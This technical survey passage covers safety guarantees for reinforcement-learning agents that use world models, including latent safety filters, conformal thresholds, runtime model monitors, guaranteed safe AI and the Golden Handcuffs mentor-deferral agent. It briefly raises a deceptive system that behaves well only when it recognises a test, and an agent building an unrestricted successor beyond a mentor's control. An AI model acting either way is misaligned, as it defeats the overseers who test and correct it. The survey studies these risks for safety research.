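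The correction does not affect the reason for using a strict cost function. If the program labels a state as unsafe three steps away instead of ten, the model has to predict only three steps and the error term falls by 70 per cent. The model must still predict motion beyond the point where operators intervened, and the data do not include that motion.

These theorems concern recognizing doomed states and do not bound the expected cost or violation probability of PROCO's final policy. Xue and colleagues report that combining PROCO with existing offline algorithms improved safety performance by more than 400 per cent on simulated tasks with only safe training data.

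## World models that learn their own state representation

The bounds so far assume that the model receives the state itself, such as a position and a speed. A robot with a camera receives images instead. Its world model usually uses an encoder $\phi$ to compress them into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state or code, and then predicts the next code. DreamerV3, used in some of the shields described earlier, works this way. A policy or safety check that receives only the code cannot distinguish between two situations with the same code, even if one is far more dangerous.

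### Two situations with one code

Suppose the learned code for a car's state records its position and whether it is breaking the speed limit, but not its exact speed. If the limit is 1, accelerating at 0.5 is safe at speed 0.9 but always breaks the limit at speed 0.97. If the car was at 0.9 in 99 per cent of the logged cases and at 0.97 in the rest, the best single prediction for this code is a violation probability of 1 per cent. That is correct on average over the log, but a policy that accelerates this way at 0.97 would break the limit every time.

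This is representation error: the code hides a difference that matters for safety. If states $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a code, the model has to make the same prediction for both. Let $P_\phi$ be the real distribution of the next code. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P_\phi(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, P_\phi(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big) \le \varepsilon(s_1,a) + \varepsilon(s_2,a).$$

In the example the left-hand side is 1, so the model error is at least 0.5 at one of the two speeds. More data cannot reduce this minimum unless the encoder changes. If the code also left out whether the car is breaking the limit, the error in predicting codes could be zero, but the model could not detect a violation.

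### Why accurate images are not enough

Developers often train the encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the image from the code, and penalise the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. Omitting a small warning light from the reconstruction hardly affects this average. If the light covers 9 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 × 128 image, omitting it raises the error by at most about 0.0005, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If the light is on in one image in a hundred, the increase over the whole dataset is at most about 0.000005.

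Even a perfect reconstruction of a camera image lacks any information the camera did not record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of missing information. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether a violation is happening now. For example, ordinary camera images may not show that a pan is overheating. In a prediction gap, the failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations do not reliably predict it. In the paper's experiments, estimation gaps kept policies from learning to steer away from danger, and prediction gaps made them intervene at the wrong time.

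Some models have no decoder and learn only to predict the next code. Such a model can predict perfectly by giving every image the same code. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which the encoder minimises its prediction loss while discarding every unstable mode of the system. An unstable mode is a motion that grows unless the controller corrects it, such as a balanced pole starting to tip.

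*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) adds a safety term to the training loss. A classifier labels each reconstructed image as safe or unsafe, and the term penalizes the encoder when that label differs from the true one. The term therefore weights a detail such as a warning light by its effect on the classification. This method requires labelled examples of danger, and it cannot recover information that is missing from the images.

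### Deep SPI and the limit on each update

A code that is adequate for one policy can also be inadequate for another. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example with two states that share a code. Under the behaviour policy $\beta$, which almost always takes the first action, the two states have nearly the same value, so merging them does no harm. The second action earns 2 in the common state but loses $2/\epsilon$ in the other, which occurs with probability $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, a policy that switches to the second action gains 2 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise, an average loss of 0.2.

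Their remedy limits how much the policy can change at once and trains the code with two losses, averaged over the states and actions that $\beta$ visits:

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big|R(s,a) - \hat R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[W\big(P_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)\Big].$$

The reward loss $L_R$ compares real and predicted rewards. The transition loss $L_P$ compares the real and predicted distributions of the next code using the Wasserstein distance $W$. If the codes are discrete and any two different codes are at distance 1, $W$ equals the total variation distance, and $L_P$ is the average model error. Giving every image the same code would make $L_P$ zero, but $L_R$ would remain large if rewards vary.

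The new policy $\pi$ must stay in a neighbourhood of $\beta$, defined by

$$2 - C \;\le\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} \;\le\; C, \qquad 1 < C < \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

for every state and every action that $\beta$ can take. It may not add new actions. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must be below 1.0101, so an action with probability 0.5 can rise to at most about 0.505 in one update.

Let $V$ be the expected discounted reward in the world and $\hat V$ its value in the model, and let $D$ be the largest ratio $\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$. If the code stays fixed during the update, the main theorem says that

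$$V(\pi) - V(\beta) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\beta) - \zeta,$$

$$\zeta = T_\beta\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K_V L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/D - \gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $T_\beta$ is the average episode length under $\beta$, and $K_V$ limits how fast the modelled value can change between codes. So the real improvement is at least the modelled improvement minus an error term.

The condition $D < 1/\gamma$ comes from the coverage ratio. By step $t$ the policy has chosen $t+1$ actions, so it is at most $D^{t+1}$ times as likely as $\beta$ to reach a given state and take a given action. Discounting multiplies the error at that step by $\gamma^t$. The sum of $\gamma^t D^{t+1}$ over all steps is $1/(1/D-\gamma)$ if $\gamma D < 1$ and infinite otherwise. The factor $T_\beta$ is needed because the losses are averages over an episode, and the whole error could fall on a single step.

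The error term is large in practice. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last 100 steps on average, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D = 1.005$. With discrete codes, $K_V$ is 100. Even if the model predicts rewards perfectly, a transition loss of 0.0001 gives $\zeta = 299$, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. Reducing $\zeta$ to 1 requires a loss of about 0.0000003.

### Estimating the error term from samples

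For discrete codes, Delgrange and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the unknown losses with estimates. They estimate the transition loss by

$$\hat L_P = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat P\big(\phi(s_i') \mid \phi(s_i), a_i\big),$$

which is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the code that actually followed. If episodes last at most $L$ steps on average, their proof requires

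$$n \ge \frac{R^* \ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\Big(L\,k\,\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma} + K_V\Big)\Big)^2$$

independent transitions to keep the sampling error in $\zeta$ below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Here $k$ is the last bracket in the formula for $\zeta$, and $R^*$ is the larger of 1 and four times the squared maximum reward. (The printed theorem misplaces part of this expression inside the logarithm.) For the example above, $\epsilon = 1$ and 95 per cent confidence take about 135 trillion transitions.

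This estimate also includes the randomness of the world itself, as log loss does, and more data would not fix this. If two next codes are equally likely and the model predicts exactly that, the true loss is 0 but $\hat L_P$ is 0.5. The estimate can therefore give a useful bound only when the next code is almost certain.

### Experiments with Deep SPI

Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze with the same trap as their two-state example. The agent sees an image of the maze and enters one of two corridors at random. Moving up at the end earns a large reward in the upper corridor and a much larger loss in the lower one. PPO, a standard algorithm that also discourages large updates, learned almost the same representation for both ends, although the images differ. It then always moved right, which gave a return of about 4.8, whereas moving up in both corridors would have given −1.1. DeepSPI,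 the algorithm based on the theory, learned distinct representations for the two ends and earned about 8.

The maze experiment respected the limit $C < 1/\gamma$. On 57 Atari games, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same losses but no limit on how they change the policy. But the Atari runs used $\gamma = 0.99$ and allowed ratios up to 1.1, well above $1/\gamma \approx 1.0101$, so the theorem does not cover them. The algorithm also removes the incentive to exceed the limit but does not enforce it. A variant that trained its policy on imagined runs, the use the main theorem describes, had a lower median score than PPO.

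### From return to violations

"Safe" in safe policy improvement means that the new policy collects at most slightly less reward than the old one. If the old policy crashes in 10 per cent of its runs, the new one may crash in 15 per cent and still count as an improvement if it collects enough reward in its other runs. The allowed loss $\zeta$ applies to each update, so small losses can add up over many updates.

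To bound violations, we would have to replace the return with the probability of entering an unsafe state within $H$ steps, and account for unsafe states that the code makes look safe. Suppose the codes are discrete and the policy reads only the code. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a run of $\beta$ enters an unsafe state whose code counts as safe, and let $L_P$ be averaged over the first $H$ steps. The coupling argument then gives

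$$p_H(\pi,P) \;\le\; p_H(\pi,\hat P) + D^H\,(H L_P + \mu).$$

For $D = 1.005$ and $H = 100$, the factor $D^H$ is 1.65. If $L_P = 0.0001$, $\mu = 0.002$ and the model predicts a violation in 0.5 per cent of runs, the bound is 2.5 per cent.

The multiplicative bound described earlier can compare the two policies directly, with $D^H$ as the factor, so it needs no model here. If the old policy violates the limit in 5 per cent of runs, the new one does so in at most 8.2 per cent. After ten such updates, however, the factor is 146. The model-based bound does not compound if engineers remeasure its terms after each update, but it helps only if the code reveals most violations.

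A related theorem already exists for probabilities. Delgrange and colleagues adapted part of their proof from *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024). That paper uses discrete codes and reach-avoid objectives, which require the agent to reach a target without entering an unsafe state.

### Reachability analysis on codes

A latent safety filter is a shield that works on the codes a world model learns. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use one to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag, a failure that is easy to see in an image but hard to describe with equations.

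They start by training a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative when code $z$ shows a failure and positive otherwise. Reachability analysis then looks for states from which failure is unavoidable. It computes a safety value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next code that the model predicts after action $a$. If the transitions are deterministic, $V(z)$ is the worst value of $\ell$ on the best possible run from $z$. In the earlier example of a car 0.5 units from a wall that needs 0.55 units to stop, $\ell$ is still positive but $V$ is already negative. Before each action, the filter predicts the next code and lets the action through if its value is above a small threshold. Otherwise a backup policy takes the action that maximises $V$.

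With random transitions, a positive $V$ does not imply a low violation probability. If an action leads to a code of value 1 with probability 0.95 and to one of value −1 with probability 0.05, its average value is 0.9, even though one run in twenty will end in a violation. In practice, reinforcement learning inside the world model also only approximates $V$.

The approximation worked well when the data covered the task. For a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle using images, the filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. Its backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where avoiding it was possible. On the real arm, a policy trained on risky demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it.

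Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter only on red Skittles bags. It still prevented spills with other colours of Skittles bag and a different table covering, but it failed with two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Probably the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as bags, but the model predicted that they would move like Skittles bags. Nakamura and colleagues state that the method currently has no formal assurances, because the model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

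### Unfamiliar states that look safe

Seo and colleagues, whose disagreement threshold was an earlier example of a trusted region, show how such a filter can become overconfident. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the zone, the predicted images showed the car suddenly somewhere safe. A filter trained on these predictions learns that driving into the zone is harmless.

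Missing data can instead make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data, their filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

A familiarity check has to consider the present code together with the proposed action. Checking only the predicted code is not enough, because the model tends to turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar outputs. In one of Seo and colleagues' tests, a filter that measured familiarity from the code alone detected 56 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 87 per cent when the action was included.

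UNISafe treats an ensemble disagreement $u$ above a threshold $\hat\epsilon$ as a failure. It measures $u$ as the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. If every member gives heads and tails equal probability for a coin toss, the outcome is uncertain but the disagreement is zero. The subtraction separates a lack of knowledge from noise that no amount of data would remove.

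### Setting a threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded scores into a threshold for a new score without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. It requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive steps of a run usually are not, because each depends on the one before.

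Suppose we have $n$ calibration scores and will observe one more. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, ignoring ties. It is therefore at most the $k$-th smallest calibration score with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. To make this probability at least $1-\alpha$, we choose

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil .$$

With 99 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. With only ten scores, $k$ would be 11, so no finite threshold guarantees 95 per cent coverage. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new cases. If 3 per cent of drives take place on ice, the scores on all of them could exceed the threshold without violating a 95 per cent guarantee.

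UNISafe gives each calibration run a single score, so that only whole runs have to be exchangeable. The score is the disagreement that at most a share $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of the run's steps exceed. The threshold $\hat\epsilon$ is the conformal one for these scores at level $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, so for a new run from the same distribution,

$$\Pr\big(\text{at most a share } \alpha_{\text{trans}} \text{ of steps have } u > \hat\epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}} .$$

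This limits false alarms on familiar runs. It does not guarantee an alarm in an unfamiliar situation, since an infinite threshold would satisfy it without ever raising an alarm. It also does not show that predictions are accurate when disagreement is low, which a trusted region requires. Seo and colleagues describe it as an assurance for one component, not the whole system.

Calibrating on recorded failures would limit missed alarms, but only for failures like the recorded ones. A conformal bound holds for any code the world model learns, but according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, the code determines how often the filter refuses safe actions. If safe and dangerous situations share a code, a filter that stops the dangerous ones will also stop the safe ones.

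Mao and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound the error in a predicted probability of safety. Their guarantee applies to averages over groups of resampled images, not to the prediction for a single image. The algorithm as printed also picks too low a rank. With 100 scores and $\alpha = 0.1$, it uses the 46th smallest score instead of the 91st, and a new score falls at or below the 46th only about 46 per cent of the time.

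In the block-pulling task described earlier, the robot failed in 41 per cent of attempts without any filter, about twice as often as with UNISafe. A variant that did not separate noise from lack of knowledge failed slightly less often than UNISafe, in 18 per cent of attempts, but left 28 per cent unfinished, more than three times UNISafe's share. A drawback of UNISafe's caution is that it overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the filter without the disagreement check.

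### Adapting to observed prediction errors

Ensemble members can all agree and still be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone missing from the training data. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle.

Their filter instead measures the distance $e_t$ between the code the model predicted and the code the encoder infers from the next image. It draws a ball of radius $q_t$ around the next prediction and scores the proposed action by the lowest safety value in that ball. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the backup policy steered away in time.

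Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. At each step, $q_t$ is roughly the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors, and

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and enlarges the ball, while each hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. Over $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

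$$r_T = \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda},$$

whatever process produces the errors. For 100 steps, $r_T$ is 0.17.

This result allows the radius to become infinite, which would make the filter reject everything. Cao and Bansal therefore cap it at a value $q_{\max}$, chosen by ordinary conformal prediction from complete calibration runs. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps whose error exceeds the capped radius is at most $\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + r_T$, where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of steps allowed to exceed the cap. In their simulated arm experiment, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ was 0.1 and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ was 0.05, so the bound over 100 steps is 47 per cent. The theorem does not limit safety violations, since a single step whose error exceeds the radius may cause an accident.

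The cap also makes exchangeability necessary again. The filter can break this condition because its backup policy produces recovery movements that may be absent from the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this and say the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The method can respond to a surprise only after the first bad prediction. It also cannot detect representation error if the missing quantity affects neither the predicted nor the inferred code.

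In simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe failed least often but left many runs unfinished, while the new filter had the highest success rate. They also replayed recorded movements on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. Searching the ball raised the total computing time to about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice that of the other filters but still fast enough for the arm's 15 decisions per second.

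## Assumptions that the data cannot check

The combined bound assumes that the labels on unsafe states are correct, that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the next one, that the world stays as it was during data collection, and that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the policy. Any of these assumptions can fail without changing the measured model error, projection error or coverage, so engineers can measure all three correctly and still certify a dangerous machine.

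### Wrong labels

Suppose the car's speedometer reads 3 per cent low, and engineers label a state as unsafe if the reading exceeds the limit of 1. A policy that keeps the reading between 0.98 and 1.00 then never appears unsafe, but the true speed is between 1.01 and 1.03, so the car breaks the limit in every run. This can happen even if the model predicts the readings exactly, the car runs the certified policy without approximation, and the logs contain plenty of such readings. More data from the same speedometer would only confirm the certificate. Engineers would need an independent measurement, for example with a radar gun, to find the mistake.

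Optimisation makes such mistakes more harmful. If the logged drivers had readings above 0.97 only 1 per cent of the time, at most 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, but a policy rewarded for speed will spend most of its time above 0.97. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) relates this to Goodhart's law, since a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

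### Hidden state

Suppose the road is wet on 30 per cent of days, and drivers accelerate hard into a certain bend only when they see that it is dry. The log records speed, position and acceleration, but not the weather. It contains no skids, so the model correctly predicts that a logged driver who accelerates hard will not skid. Held-out data from the same drivers give a model error of 0. Coverage is also good, because drivers accelerate hard on 70 per cent of days, which makes $\kappa$ only 1.4. But a policy that accelerates hard every day will skid whenever the road is wet, which is in 30 per cent of its runs.

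The drivers used information about the weather that the logs lack. Suwandi notes that such logs may not satisfy the assumptions of the coverage theorem. Retraining on them cannot recover the missing information, but trial runs of the new policy on ordinary days would soon reveal the problem.

A record can also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action. Checking the model's reward predictions would not reveal this difference.

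### A world that changes

Suppose the model is perfect and the certified policy accelerates at 0.9 from speed 0.9, then brakes at 0.1. Its two-step violation probability is 0. A software update then raises the engine coefficient from 0.1 to 0.11. The speed after the first step is now between 0.989 and 1.009, and the car exceeds the limit in 45 per cent of runs. Every measurement was correct when the engineers made it. Testing on the most recent data can reveal gradual drift, but not the effect of a future update.

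Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that such changes will happen, particularly with powerful AI, whose use is likely to create new situations.

### People who respond to the policy

Suppose one driver in 1,000 cuts in front of the car at a junction, and the car fails to keep its minimum distance in half of these cases. The violation probability is 0.05 per cent per junction. Other drivers then learn that the car always gives way, and 60 per cent of them start cutting in. The violation probability rises to 30 per cent, although neither the car nor its policy has changed.

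A short trial would not have revealed this, because drivers need time to learn what the car does. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. The result of a million test miles may no longer hold if people get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

An attacker can exploit even a very small average error. Suppose one sticker pattern in 10,000 makes a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Tests with random patterns will give an error rate of about 0.01 per cent, but someone who finds the pattern can cause the error every time.

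### Checking the model while the machine runs

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, proposed a way to notice when a model stops being valid. An engineer first uses a theorem prover to show that a controller is safe under certain equations of motion. The proof usually permits several actions in each state. Software then derives two runtime checks from it:

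- The controller monitor determines which actions the proof permits in the current state.
- The model monitor compares the last transition with the equations. If a car at speed $v$ accelerated at $A$ for $t$ seconds, for example, its speed must have risen by $At$ and its position by $vt + At^2/2$.

The learning algorithm must choose a permitted action until a transition fails to match the equations. It may then choose any action, because the proof no longer applies.

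Fulton and Platzer prove that every state is safe, even during learning, if the equations describe the environment correctly and the machine can observe its full state. They tested the learned policies in a simulation of one car following another, from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy never crashed, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of those states. But the monitored policy was so cautious that it lost the car in front from 12,375 of them.

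The next tests deliberately violated the equations by sometimes moving the simulated cars 2 units closer together. With a 5 per cent chance of this shift, the monitored policy crashed from at most seven starting states. In a further test with a 50 per cent chance, it crashed from 41. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the equations reduced this number to 34.

The model monitor checks a transition only after it has happened, which can be too late. In the software-update example, the old model allows next speeds between 0.98 and 1.00, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the speed exceeds 1.00, which is already a violation. The monitor is more likely to catch the change in time if the car first accelerates at lower speeds. At speed 0.5, each acceleration of 0.9 has a 45 per cent chance of giving a reading that the old model rules out without breaking the limit, so ten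 of them will almost certainly reveal the change.

Other failures never trigger an alarm. The faulty speedometer's readings fit the model perfectly, and the model already allows for an occasional driver cutting in. Detecting the aggressive drivers takes a statistical check of how often drivers cut in. At the old rate, the chance of three cases in ten junctions would be one in eight million, so the check would detect the change quickly, but probably after some violations.

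An alarm helps only if the machine can then do something safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they call for a trustworthy backup system. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of certificate to AI systems far more capable than a car's controller. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability of a violation.

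One example is a machine that synthesises DNA. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification would require the machine to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins, and the verifier would check that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a set limit.

Testing alone arguably cannot give strong guarantees, because it assumes that the test inputs resemble those in deployment. A deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well only there. But a proof in a world model also depends on how accurate the model is. If a policy is proved safe in the model over $n$ steps, the coupling argument shows that it stays safe in the world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest chance of a model error at any step. For this bound to guarantee a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe over 10,000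 steps, $\epsilon$ must be at most about one in ten million.

Engineers could try to learn the specification from human judgements, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most sources of data do not determine a person's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. A label error could therefore remain however many judgements the engineers collect.

### Can anyone validate a model of people?

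In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only errors in the code. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

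Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Engineers trying to prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation would not know whose minds to model, since the user could send the answer to anyone. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the biological proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

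Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can contain a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier can then check that the system is safe for all of them. This is the same idea as the worst-case dynamics in REVEL, and it avoids estimating probabilities for human choices.

It is hard to choose the set of human behaviours that the model should allow. If other drivers may do anything their cars can physically do, the certified car can probably never enter a junction. If the model assumes that they stop at red lights, the car can cross, but the proof fails when someone does not stop. For a chatbot, a set containing every possible human reaction would include someone responding to a harmless sentence with violence, so the verifier would have to reject every answer. Narrowing the set requires claims about how people behave, which somebody must test,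 and that behaviour may change once the system is in use.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's authors, answers such criticisms. In the discussion below it, a critic asked how anyone would produce a sound, conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Another comment there calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and useful, but supports runtime monitoring.

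Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing. A plan can succeed because the AI corrects its mistakes along the way, and the AI needs only one successful route, whereas a verifier must rule out every harmful one. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They also reply more generally that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit does make them easier to challenge, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

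Their strongest reply is to limit the task. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens requires a reliable way to recognise their sequences, but not a simulation of the human body. Similarly, proving that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials does not require a model of what an intruder would do afterwards. Martinez Suñe adds, in a reply to Dickson, that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach does not depend on proving a failure rate of zero. These replies answer much of the objection for narrow tools, but they do not show how to certify a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

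### The shift towards software

The largest programme in this area has moved towards tasks that are easier to model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it in 2024, hoping to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first application.

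ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. ARIA's call for proposals also provided for a separate team to attack the verified components. The programme aims to later cover physical systems such as energy networks, with monitors that compare observations with the model. It ends in late 2027.

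AI is making proofs easier to produce, but a proof does not validate the model it depends on. Ammann expects that as proof search improves, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check.

### Keeping many theories in play

Another approach uses many world models at once. Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, which Bengio set out in 2024. It gives each theory of the world a probability based on how plausible the theory was before seeing the data and how well it fits the data. Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so neural networks would learn to approximate them, and further computation could improve the approximation even while the system is running.

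Averaging risk over theories can hide a serious danger. If a theory with probability 0.03 predicts violations in 30 per cent of runs and the others predict none, the average is 0.9 per cent. A more cautious rule takes the highest risk under any theory with a probability of at least 0.01, which here is 30 per cent. This bounds the real risk if the true theory is among those considered and its probability is at least 0.01.

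The data may never show which theory is true. If two theories make different predictions only at speeds missing from the logs, their relative probabilities stay at the values the engineers chose at the start, however much data the logs contain.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses this lack of evidence to make an agent cautious. The agent considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers environments in which the reward can fall to $-L$, a large loss. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and could lose a lot.

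If the highest discounted average reward the agent expects falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. The mentor can be a person or another AI. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

The safety proof considers an event $E$ that has never happened, such as accelerating beside a school. Among the agent's theories is one in which everything continues as before until $E$ happens, after which the reward is $-L$ forever. Past data cannot rule this theory out, because $E$ is new. If the agent gives it probability $p$, the expected reward after $E$ is at most

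$$1 \cdot (1-p) + (-L) \cdot p = 1 - (L+1)p .$$

An action that completes $E$ has a value of −1 or lower if $p \ge 2/(L+1)$, which means $p \ge 0.002$ for $L = 999$. The agent acts on its own only if its best action has a value above −1, so it will not choose such an action.

The probability $p$ depends on how simple $E$ is. If the shortest program that recognises $E$ has $K(E)$ bits, $p$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(E)}$. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

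$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant, the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. Covering events whose descriptions are ten bits longer requires an $L$ about 1,000 times as large.

This guarantee avoids several of the earlier assumptions. Nobody has to label $E$ as unsafe, and the environments can depend on the whole history, so they can include hidden variables, changes over time and people who respond to the agent. But the agent can recognise only events that appear in its own history. The guarantee is also weaker for outcomes than for actions. Accelerating beside a school is an action, but a collision is an outcome that appears only in the next observation, so the theorem guarantees only that a mentor takes over after the first collision.

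The agent also performs nearly as well as its best mentor at almost all times in the long run. The expected number of steps on which it defers for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. This limit is finite but can be large. For $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, it is about 7 million steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limitations. No computer can run their agent exactly. The mentors must never cause the event the agent is meant to avoid, even in situations that other policies have created. The agent avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones, so it may be unable to achieve things its mentors cannot. It might also build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

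### The same deferrals but different failures

A practical version would have to replace the ideal predictor with a learned one, which Suwandi examines for runs of limited length. If the probabilities that the ideal and learned models assign to any event differ by at most $b$ under every policy the agent might choose, the predicted values can differ by up to $(L+1)b$, because returns range from $-L$ to 1. Suwandi's coverage theorem can supply such a $b$. An agent using the learned model is certain to make the same decision about deferring as one using the ideal model only if the ideal value is more than $(L+1)b$ from the threshold, with an additional allowance if planning is inexact.

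A larger $L$ requires a more accurate model. With a threshold of −1, the ideal value can be at most 2 above the threshold, so for $L = 999$, $b$ must be below 0.002 to guarantee agreement in any case where the ideal agent acts on its own. If $\kappa = 10$ for every policy, this requires a training error of about one millionth of a bit. Making $L$ 1,000 times as large, to cover the more complicated events, would require a training error about a million times smaller.

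Suwandi also gives a cautious rule, under which the learned agent defers whenever the learned value is at most $(L+1)b$ above the threshold. This ensures that it defers whenever the ideal agent would. With $L = 999$ and $b = 0.002$, however, the margin is 2 and no value can exceed 1, so the learned agent always defers.

The two agents can agree perfectly about when to defer and still not be equally safe. In Suwandi's Example 6, an agent chooses once between two actions and doesn't know which of two equally likely environments it is in. In environment A, action 0 earns a reward of 1 and action 1 earns nothing, which counts as a failure. In environment B, the rewards are reversed.

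The ideal agent gives both actions a value of 0.5 and breaks the tie by choosing action 0. A tiny error in the learned model raises the value of action 1 to 0.51, so the learned agent chooses action 1. The threshold for deferring is 0, so neither agent defers. In environment A, the learned agent always fails and the ideal agent never does, even though the training error is only 0.00014 bits and the coverage ratio is 2.

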